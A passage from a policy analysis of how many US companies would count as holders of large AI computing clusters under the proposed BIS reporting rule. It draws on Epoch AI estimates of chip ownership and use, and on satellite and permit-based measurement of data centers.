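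If someone did pass 10^26 operations this way, they would still have to report the run, because BIS's training test did not depend on the hardware. But the hardware count includes only companies that could do the training alone, so it could still be zero. Ten companies with 10,000 H100s each would all be below the hardware threshold, although together they would own enough chips for a reportable run in about a month.

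This omission is minor at present because a company able to organize a run of that size can usually rent a proper cluster. It would matter more if the method worked nearly as well at large scale, because the networking condition would then exclude adequate hardware.

### Clusters that only serve models

Many large clusters do no training and instead run finished models for customers, which the industry calls inference. BIS's test was based on how fast a cluster could be "for AI training", regardless of its actual use. An inference cluster of 60,000 H100s with fast links would therefore have been reportable, assuming the 8-bit speed. This was reasonable, because its owner could switch the machines to training within days.

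Specialized chips are harder to classify. Google sells a second eighth-generation chip, the TPU 8i, for inference and post-training. BIS's definition of training included reinforcement learning, so a cluster of these chips would count even though pretraining on it might be slow. If a chip could run models but not train them, its maximum training speed would presumably be zero, and no cluster of such chips would be large enough to report.

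Networking may exclude more of these clusters than the choice of chip does. A company serving a model typically runs many separate copies, each on one rack or a few machines, and the copies exchange little data. An owner who will only ever use a site this way can save money with slower links between racks. If those links are slower than 300 Gbit/s, the site counts as many small clusters under the rule, and the owner may have nothing to report despite having as many chips as a leading developer.

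The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that BIS ask each holder what share of its cluster goes to training, to inference and to work unrelated to AI. BIS could then have published separate counts of the companies that have the hardware and the companies that use it for training. BIS would have needed the cooperation of cloud companies, which do not always know what their customers are running.

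### Existing owners

Unlike the order, the rule's operative text listed only events, such as acquiring a cluster. On a narrow reading, it did not cover a company that already had a cluster and made no changes.

BIS's explanation supports the wider reading in one place and the narrower one in another. It wrote that "all covered U.S. persons with models or clusters exceeding the technical thresholds" should notify it every quarter, which would include existing owners. A few lines later, it defined the relevant activities as developing a model or cluster, or intending to within six months. At least one law firm, Winston & Strawn, assumed the wider reading. Its *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) paraphrased the duty as applying to organizations that plan to "acquire, develop, or otherwise possess" a cluster.

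CCIA found the reporting duties unclear for a cluster that a company had already reported and was still operating, and suggested that BIS accept a short confirmation in place of a full report. In *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), SIIA asked BIS whether clusters in continuous use needed ongoing reports, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a similar question.

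All three were asking about clusters that BIS would already know about, but the more serious gap was clusters that nobody had reported. The January 2024 survey had probably missed cloud companies that trained no models, so a company like that which bought its chips before the rule took effect might never have told BIS about them. Most large cloud companies keep expanding, and an expansion would probably count as "developing" a cluster, so the companies most likely to be missing were those that had made one large purchase and stopped.

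A single inventory at the start would have fixed this. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) recommended that each company's first notification also cover its earlier activities. Chaudhry also proposed a registry of large collections of chips in the United States, which would record existing hardware whether or not anyone bought more. But the proposed registry used the order's definition of a cluster, so it would have missed the linked sites in Ohio and Indiana.

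### Tenants and landlords

In ordinary legal usage, possession means physical control and does not require ownership. A tenant, for example, possesses a rented apartment. Neither the order nor the rule defined possession for computing clusters, so the following answers are only the most likely ones.

| Situation | Under the order | Under the rule's operative text |
|---|---|---|
| A company bought a cluster in 2023 and still runs it unchanged | Reports | Arguably does not report |
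| A company buys a cluster after the rule takes effect | Reports | Reports |
| An investment vehicle buys a cluster and leases it out | Reports | Reports |
| A tenant leases a whole cluster and runs the machines with its own staff | Probably reports | Probably reports when the lease starts |
| A customer uses a cloud company's cluster over the internet | Probably does not report | Probably does not report |

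The tenant and the cloud customer in the last two rows may be equally able to train a model. Both might have exclusive use of 100,000 chips for five years. The tenant would count as a hardware holder because its employees can enter the building, but the cloud customer would not, because another company's employees maintain the machines. If BIS wanted to know who could develop a model, long-term exclusive use would have been a more useful criterion than physical control.

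Several companies can also report the same cluster. When AI XPV Platform buys racks of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, the vehicle has acquired a cluster if the chips are fast enough and properly linked. If Anthropic runs the machines itself, it has probably come into possession of the same cluster. A contractor that assembles the racks for them might also be "developing" it. BIS would receive two or three truthful notifications and have to recognize that they described the same chips.

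It could do that most easily by comparing addresses. The order required holders to report each cluster's location and total computing power, but BIS's list of follow-up topics did not include clusters. The list was not exhaustive, so BIS could have asked about them anyway. MIRI recommended adding a topic on the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters, with an inventory of the chips and a description of the links between them.

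MIRI also wanted holders to report any hardware they had sold or disposed of in the previous six months, and to identify the buyers. This would have helped keep the count current, because under BIS's proposal a company that had sold its only cluster would have sent the same quarterly statement of no applicable activities as a company that still had one.

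## Who owns the AI chips and who uses them

No American company has to report its AI chips to the federal government, so outsiders counting hardware holders have to start from chip sales. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips manufacturers have sold and how many each company owns. It separately estimates how much computing the leading developers use.

### From Nvidia's revenue to Meta's chips

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing capacity. The company reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter, but not how many chips of each model it sold. Epoch AI estimates those numbers by splitting the revenue among the models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and dividing each amount by an estimated price. For the third quarter of 2022, it estimated that Nvidia sold about 215,000 A100s, the model before the H100, at around $12,000 each, with a range of 166,000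 to 279,000 chips. Nvidia has disclosed one set of totals to check the method against. Through October 2025, it had shipped four million chips from the H100's generation, Hopper, and three million from the next, Blackwell.

Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro, so its direct sales don't show who ends up with the chips. But it estimates how much goes to its largest final customers. For most of 2025 it attributed about half of its data center revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said its top five customers, which presumably include Meta, accounted for a little over half.

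These statements limit what the group can own, but not what any one member owns. To get from the group to Meta, Epoch AI went through these steps:

1. Bloomberg analysts estimated in January 2025 that Meta accounted for 9.3 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. Their estimate five months earlier was 10 percent. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, which works out to about 8.4 percent. Epoch AI settled on 9.5 percent.
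2. Nvidia's total revenue includes gaming chips and other products that Meta has little reason to buy. Data centers brought in about 88 percent of the total, so Meta's share of that part was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11 percent.
3. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before. That is implausible for a company that was rapidly building AI data centers, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 percent.
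4. Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5 to 10 percent less per chip than smaller cloud companies. A given amount of money therefore buys them 3 to 6 percent more chips than the average price implies.
5. A computer program repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing Nvidia's total sales and Meta's share at random from plausible ranges. The middle result for the end of 2025 is 1.84 million H100-equivalents, and 90 percent of the results fall between 1.4 and 2.4 million.
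6. A similar calculation for AMD's chips adds about 460,000, for a total of 2.31 million.

The adjustment in step 3 is a judgment. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got about 11 percent for Meta and 18 percent for Microsoft, but it kept 13 percent and 21 percent in its model. There is even less evidence for the AMD figure, which is based mainly on Omdia's estimate that Meta bought about half of the units of AMD's leading AI chip in 2024.

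In January 2024, Meta said it aimed to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of that year. Epoch AI's model puts Meta's total on that date at 603,000 H100-equivalents counting only Nvidia chips, or 829,000 with AMD chips included. Meta never confirmed that it had reached its target, so this is only a partial check, but it suggests that the estimate is roughly the right size.

### Eight identified American owners

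The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, with 90 percent ranges where they are available.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million (4.3 to 5.9 million) | Broadcom's revenue from TPUs; share of Nvidia's sales |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | Share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | Amazon's own Trainium chips; share of Nvidia's sales |
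| Meta | 2.3 million (1.9 to 2.8 million) | Share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | One analyst firm's estimate; capital spending |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 (811,000 to 866,000) | The power capacity it discloses |
| SpaceX | about 550,000 | Company statements about its data centers |
| Tesla | 120,000 (September 2025) | Its own statement to investors |

Google owns the most AI computing capacity because of its TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts their capacity at almost four million H100-equivalents, more than Microsoft owns in total. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

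Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's chips is one of the better ones. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI converted the added power into chips and included some that were probably waiting for installation. It then calculated that the installed chips would have earned $4.9 billion at typical rental prices in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

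All eight companies own more than the 50,500 H100s that BIS's proposed threshold for clusters implies at 8 bits. That doesn't prove that each has a cluster above the threshold, because the chips could be at separate sites, but the seven largest very likely do. Tesla, with 120,000, would lack such a cluster only if it had spread its chips over at least three unconnected sites.

These holdings have grown a lot since then. By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in its two large data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and supplies them, shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our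 latest work*. That is more than half of Google's total TPU capacity at the end of 2025.

This growth may have pushed companies that were too small to identify in 2025 past the threshold, which would raise the count. It makes little difference for the eight, which were already above it.

### The quarter of Nvidia's chips without a named owner

Epoch AI labels roughly a quarter of the computing capacity Nvidia has sold "Other", which is what remains after subtracting the identified owners' share. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the remainder is over three million, enough for about 60 clusters at the threshold.

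Many of the owners in the "Other" group are not American. About 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 came from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that foreign governments promote and companies mostly own. If the same share applied to all the chips Nvidia has sold, these projects would have about two million H100-equivalents, and subtracting them would leave a little over one million in "Other", or about 25 clusters. Chips smuggled to China must also be subtracted. Smugglers may have sent the equivalent of 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s there in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. The two deductions may overlap, but together they could account for nearly all the chips in the group.

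The remaining chips belong to American neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialize in AI, such as Lambda), businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific institutions such as the national laboratories. Epoch AI has no full breakdown. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, but many presumably own too few chips to affect the count. The number of unidentified American companies with a large enough cluster could therefore be close to zero or as high as 20.

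Such a company would have had to spend about $1 billion. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 20,000 of them are enough to reach the threshold, at a little under $50,000 each including networking. Lenders and suppliers usually know about a purchase that size, but it wouldn't show up in Epoch AI's estimates. It is about 0.4 percent of what Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, and the 90 percent range for Google's holdings alone is 30 times as wide. Better estimates of the hyperscalers' shares wouldn't identify the buyer, so a government would need to get the name from the company, its suppliers or its landlord.

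Nvidia, the world's largest seller of AI chips, probably also develops dual-use foundation models, but it may have to be left off the list of hardware holders. Although its inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, chips in a warehouse don't form a cluster. Epoch AI knows of no Nvidia-owned data center on the scale of the leading ones, and the company uses neoclouds' machines for at least some of its own research.

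### How much five developers were using

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table of owners because they rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers them and three other developers. Its estimates for December 2025 include computing power used for research, training and running finished models.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
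|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI's row has the best evidence. OpenAI is the only one of the five companies to have published its total power capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Including its share of the surrounding equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts and a Blackwell chip about 2,090. At those rates, 1.9 gigawatts could power 1.3 million H100s, or enough Blackwell chips to equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales, which gives a figure between the two. It also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of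 $16.3 billion by rental prices and got nearly the same figure, 1.64 million.

The estimate for Anthropic relies on a less neutral source, a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. In it, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of what OpenAI had. OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor look small, and the wider range partly allows for that. A much lower total is unlikely, because Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

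To estimate how many chips Google DeepMind uses, Epoch AI started with the five million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumed that 69 percent, or 3.4 million, were in operation. The lab's share of those is mostly guesswork. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI computing went to its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes businesses' use of the lab's Gemini models. Epoch AI guessed that the lab accounted for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the rest, or 46 percent overall. Meta's lab shares the company's chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, and Epoch AI guessed that the lab got about half of the chips in operation.

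SpaceX's range is narrow because nearly all of its computing was in two data centers that it has described in detail. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000.

The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are not quite comparable. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers. Epoch AI left those chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI neither paid for nor controlled them. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25 percent. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models in much the same way, but Anthropic pays for that computing, so Epoch AI included it. It makes up about 10 percent of Anthropic's total.

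The table covers only five of the eight probable developers of dual-use foundation models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the amount of computing that Microsoft's and Amazon's own model teams use as unknown but possibly large. Companies of that size could give a small research team enough chips for a very large training run without visibly changing their totals.

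### Less than half of the world's AI computing

The same article concluded that the five developers together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their share depends on how many of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold were running. About 16 million were running if a chip takes three months to go into operation, and about 12 million if it takes six.

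The five medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of 16 million. If installation takes six months, only 12 million chips were running, and Google and Meta had fewer running for their labs to use. Reducing those two estimates accordingly brings the sum to about 5.6 million, or 47 percent of 12 million, compared with 51 percent without the reduction. The share is therefore still below half, but only narrowly.

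The rest went to recommender systems, smaller developers, image and video models, science, and other uses. A large part of American AI hardware therefore belongs to companies that could train a dual-use foundation model but use their chips for something else.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's computing capacity has probably risen since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If the two companies' capacity quadruples every year while the world's triples, their combined share will double in about two and a half years.

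### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX trains its own models and rents chips to three other companies that train models or plan to. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's data centers near Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October, although Google already owned more AI computing than any other company and was renting some of it to Anthropic.

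Reflection AI, a start-up that raised $2 billion to build open models, is paying SpaceX $150 million a month to rent AI chips. At the price Google pays, that would rent about 18,000 chips, or roughly 45,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. A count by ownership would list those chips under SpaceX and show no hardware for Reflection AI.

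These arrangements can change faster than the records. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centers has separate columns for the owner and the user. It lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in entries dated September 2024 and February 2025, more than a year before the rental began. The user column apparently shows the current tenant, so anyone using those entries to work out who had the hardware in 2024 would name the wrong company.

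It has also become harder to tell who owns a chip from its make. Epoch AI assigned every TPU through 2025 to Google, which was reasonable while Google only rented them out. But Google has started selling TPU systems to other companies, and SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. Some of Broadcom's recent shipments are therefore for customers other than Google.

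### Companies that exist to hold title

Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. In April, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own them. The one gigawatt of TPUs planned for 2026 is about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That would make Anthropic a larger owner than Oracle was at the end of 2025.

The financing probably changed who owns the chips. Broadcom worked with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to pay for the hardware, and closed the first $35 billion in June for Anthropic's one-gigawatt deployment, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The deal's size and customer match those of AI XPV Platform, the company created to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If it is the same transaction, Anthropic ordered the chips and will use them, but AI XPV Platform owns them.

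Other data centers also have divided ownership. SpaceX shares ownership of Colossus 2 with outside investors, and Meta will share ownership of its planned Hyperion data center. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys all the computing hardware, while the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or partly own the site. OpenAI uses the machines but has no known ownership stake.

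In such cases, Epoch AI attributes chips to the company that controls them, regardless of legal title, so it counts all of Colossus 2 as SpaceX's. But when a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch attributes them to the cloud company, even if the contract gives the developer exclusive use for years. This rule works for estimating totals, but an "owner" may hold only part of the title or be unable to use its chips until a lease ends.

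Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) uses a similar rule. It lists Nvidia chips by "owner/operator" and doesn't count them again for tenants. When the owner and the operator are different companies, someone still has to choose which one to list.

### One, two or four companies near Memphis

The number of hardware holders at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in late 2026 depends on the rule for counting them. This assumes that SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI, owns Colossus 1 outright, and that SpaceXAI and the outside investors hold Colossus 2 through one jointly owned company, which SpaceX controls.

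| Counting rule | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner of the chips | SpaceXAI and the jointly owned company | 2 |
| User | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI | 4 |
| Parent of the owners | SpaceX | 1 |

BIS's proposed rule applied to each legal entity, so it would probably have produced something close to the count of two. That count is the least useful of the three, because the jointly owned company has no plans of its own and a letter to it would go to SpaceX's lawyers. Officials who want to know how many organizations could start a large training run should count users, plus any owner that could take its chips back at short notice. If they want one responsible contact for each site, they should count parent companies.

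Adding the chips that companies own to the chips that companies use counts some chips twice, because most of the developers' computing runs on the hyperscalers' chips. The five hyperscalers owned about 14.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the five developers used about 6.1 million. The sum, 20.4 million, is slightly more than all the AI chips ever sold, according to Epoch AI's figures.

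### Chips in transit, omitted chips and chips abroad

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which is often a server manufacturer. The manufacturer then has to build and ship the servers, and the final owner has to install them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. In early 2025, overheating in new Blackwell racks reportedly delayed many deployments by months. The estimates for the hyperscalers therefore include chips that were not yet running. The SpaceX estimate mostly excludes such chips because it starts from data centers in operation, so a comparison with Google slightly understates SpaceX's relative holdings.

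Epoch AI relied heavily on a few analysts, whose estimates of Nvidia's customers mostly date from 2024 and January 2025. It had a usable estimate for Oracle from only one firm. These weaknesses could change the order of the companies in the table but are unlikely to change which companies it lists. Even with half the estimated number of chips, Oracle would have about ten times as many as the threshold requires.

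The estimates also leave out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI considers those programs small next to Google's and Amazon's, but they are growing. Broadcom expects to deploy three gigawatts of Meta's own chips through 2028 and 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's in 2027, its chief executive said in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). A count limited to the brands of chip Epoch AI now tracks would miss both companies' chips.

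Epoch AI doesn't track which country the chips are in. American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad, so their totals overstate the amount of AI hardware in the United States. This wouldn't affect a count of companies for most hyperscalers, since each presumably has a large enough cluster at home. But suppose a smaller American cloud company had 60,000 H100s, all in Norway and owned by a Norwegian subsidiary. An estimate based on sales would count the company as a hardware holder, but the cluster would probably have gone unreported because BIS's proposed rule did not cover foreign subsidiaries. A foreign cloud company that put the same chips in Texas would add to the hardware in the United States but not to the number of American owners, unless it formed an American subsidiary to hold them.

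## Measuring data centers from satellite images, permits and power supply

Estimates based on chip sales don't show where a company's chips are, or whether enough of them are in one place to form a large cluster. To find out, an outsider has to look at the buildings that house them. A large AI data center uses as much electricity as a city and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs a lot of outdoor equipment. Satellites can photograph this equipment, and it often requires a public permit.

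### Finding a site

The search for a data center usually starts with a tip. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch AI's researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because these matched the ones at an Amazon site in Indiana. Researchers also find sites by accident, as when Epoch AI was looking for Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

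Three features together distinguish a data center from a similar-looking warehouse in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images about every three days. Their ten-meter pixels are small enough to show land clearing and new buildings, but not fans. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels about 30 centimeters wide, and each image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

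The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cautions that it may not be feasible to find data centers in satellite images without already knowing roughly where they are. The method is therefore more likely to find companies that reporters already follow. It may miss a company that quietly fills an existing building with chips, since there may be no news coverage and no new construction visible in the images.

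### From fans to megawatts to chips

Epoch AI estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. It then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than that equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better evidence.

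One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which is about 212 megawatts using standard industry conversion factors.

Converting power to chips takes one more division:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the other equipment

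BIS's proposed cluster threshold is equivalent to 50,500 H100s running at 8 bits, which would need about 73 megawatts of IT power at 1,450 watts per chip. A cluster of Blackwell chips, at 2,090 watts each, would reach the threshold at about 42 megawatts.

### Colossus 1, step by step

The Federation of American Scientists applied most of these steps to SpaceX's Colossus 1, using an image from October 19, 2025. The local utility and the operator have published figures that can be compared with the result.

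1. **Substations.** Three are visible. The utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published the capacities of two: 8 megawatts for an existing one and 150 for one it planned. The third is about as large as the planned one, which suggests another 150 and a total of 308. The utility later gave the total as 300 megawatts.
2. **Gas turbines.** Officials had offered xAI, which then ran the site, permits for 15 temporary turbines. Photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 by April 2025. xAI began removing the extra ones after complaints, officials approved 15 permanent turbines that July, and 12 were visible in October.
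3. **Cooling.** The site has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's model puts its power between roughly 200 and 500 megawatts.
4. **Chips.** At a PUE of 1.4 and 1,450 watts per chip, 200 megawatts could run about 98,000 H100s and 500 megawatts could run about 246,000.

The published figure was 200,000 chips, within that range. An analyst who relied on the utility's 300 megawatts would have calculated about 148,000, roughly a quarter too few, probably because that figure covers only grid power. By the same formulas, 200,000 H100s need about 406 megawatts at full load, and the turbines could provide the rest.

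The wide range hardly affects a count of hardware holders, because even 98,000 H100s is nearly twice the threshold. Epoch AI now bases its estimate for Colossus 1 on the chips the company has disclosed, which it considers more reliable than counting fans.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Based on the specifications of cooling equipment, errors could be as large as a factor of two, but where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. This comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model using some of the same figures.

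Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps catch such mistakes. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six sources, including company statements, cooling equipment and chip numbers. The resulting estimates of each building's total power range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At a PUE of 1.4, that leaves 105 megawatts per building for computing, enough for about 50,000 Blackwell chips, or 126,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now lists the whole campus at 824 megawatts and just over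 a million H100-equivalents.

Errors of this size change a count only for sites near the threshold. Epoch AI uses a wider margin of error, a factor of 1.5, for computing capacity at sites that have not held the record, so the doubtful cases are those with estimates between about 34,000 and 76,000 H100-equivalents. In its June 2026 data, Stream Phoenix in Arizona had 46,000 and STACK Infrastructure's NVA02 in northern Virginia had 61,000. Either site could add a company to the count, but the data named no chip owner for either.

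### What Epoch AI's database covers

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes a database that at launch covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The database has since expanded to other countries.

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% of chips delivered |
| March 31, 2026 | not stated | 26% |
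| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | 96 | 46% (90 percent range: 30 to 79%) |

An earlier dataset, built from public reports for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Satellite images and permits have clearly helped raise that share, though some of the increase comes from more staff time and more sites to look at.

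The share of computing covered is a poor guide to the share of companies covered, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first. It includes American sites that will have at least roughly 100 megawatts of IT power when complete, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A company with Blackwell chips would meet BIS's speed threshold with less than half that power.

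The June data can still yield the names of eight chip owners that had at least one American site above 50,500 H100-equivalents: Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. All but Fluidstack were already on the list based on chip sales. Fluidstack had about 110,000 H100-equivalents at Lake Mariner in New York State. The company began in Britain, so whether it counts as American would depend on which of its legal entities holds the chips. Tesla was on the chip-sales list but has no site in the June data.

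The rows need checking before the data is used for a count, because one entry, "TEST for cooling quantities", repeats every figure for Google's Omaha site. Epoch AI also groups buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart into one data center, whether or not a network joins them, so a site above the threshold may not be a single reportable cluster.

### The largest site doubles every seven months

Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI based this rate on ten past record-holders. When it varied the estimates at random to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, because newer chips do more work per watt.

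With growth this fast, the largest sites soon far exceed a fixed threshold. When BIS published its proposal in September 2024, the largest site in the data was Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, twice the threshold. The largest today, Colossus 2, has 1.1 million, or 22 times the threshold.

More companies pass the threshold as ordinary sites grow too. In the June data, Google and xAI were the only identified owners with an American site above it at the end of September 2024. By June 2026 there were eight such owners. The true increase was probably smaller, because the database omits most data centers that opened before 2024.

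A threshold at half the capacity of the largest site would now be about 556,000 H100-equivalents. At least five sites exceed it, each with a different owner: SpaceX, Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. So few owners would be convenient to supervise, but the threshold would exclude CoreWeave, whose site in Denton, Texas, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. At 40 percent utilization, that site could perform 10^26 operations in about 11 days.

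In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so the record may not rise much before then. A fixed threshold would keep getting less selective in the meantime, because smaller owners are still building.

### From announcement to operation

A company that plans to develop a model may be building a data center for it. Construction is hard to hide because each stage usually leaves some evidence, though the stages can overlap or vary in order.

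| Stage | What an outsider may find |
|---|---|
| Announcement | A final size and an opening date, often without the steps between |
| Land | A tax agreement or cleared ground |
| Permits | The number of buildings, and the number and size of generators or turbines |
| Grid connection | A substation, or a statement from the utility |
| Construction | Foundations, then steel, a roof and cooling equipment |
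| Operation | Finished buildings with working power and cooling |

Permits for backup generators can help estimate a data center's power demand early, because a company has to specify the equipment before it builds anything. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. This method is becoming less reliable, since some of the largest AI data centers have far less backup power than they would need to run at full load.

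Epoch AI estimates that a building will start operating 150 days after its roof is complete. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a data center typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The sites in Epoch AI's original database took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power.

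An outsider who watches a data center being built can learn of a planned cluster well before it falls within the six-month horizon in BIS's proposed rule. This works only for companies that build, because a start-up can obtain a large cluster by renting part of a finished data center, which leaves no construction to observe.

Company announcements alone are a weak basis for dating a data center's construction. In April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna reported that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image taken 18 days earlier. The visible framework, which may be what Khazna meant by "steel structures", was only nearing completion that August. Khazna had first said the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of its initial phase to December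 2026.

### Fairwater Wisconsin and other late projects

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is the largest planned data center that Epoch AI tracks, with a projected IT power of 2,263 megawatts. In November 2025, Epoch AI used construction progress and permits to forecast that the first phase would operate in March 2026 and the whole site by September 2027. In the June data, the first phase begins operating in mid-April, with about 450,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026, Epoch AI had moved its forecast for the whole site to the second quarter of 2028, at least seven months later. Microsoft had paused construction of the second phase in January 2025, an early sign that the original plan would slip.

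The delay doesn't affect the number of hardware holders, because Microsoft has other large clusters. For a company building its only cluster, the same delay would postpone its move from planning to having the hardware.

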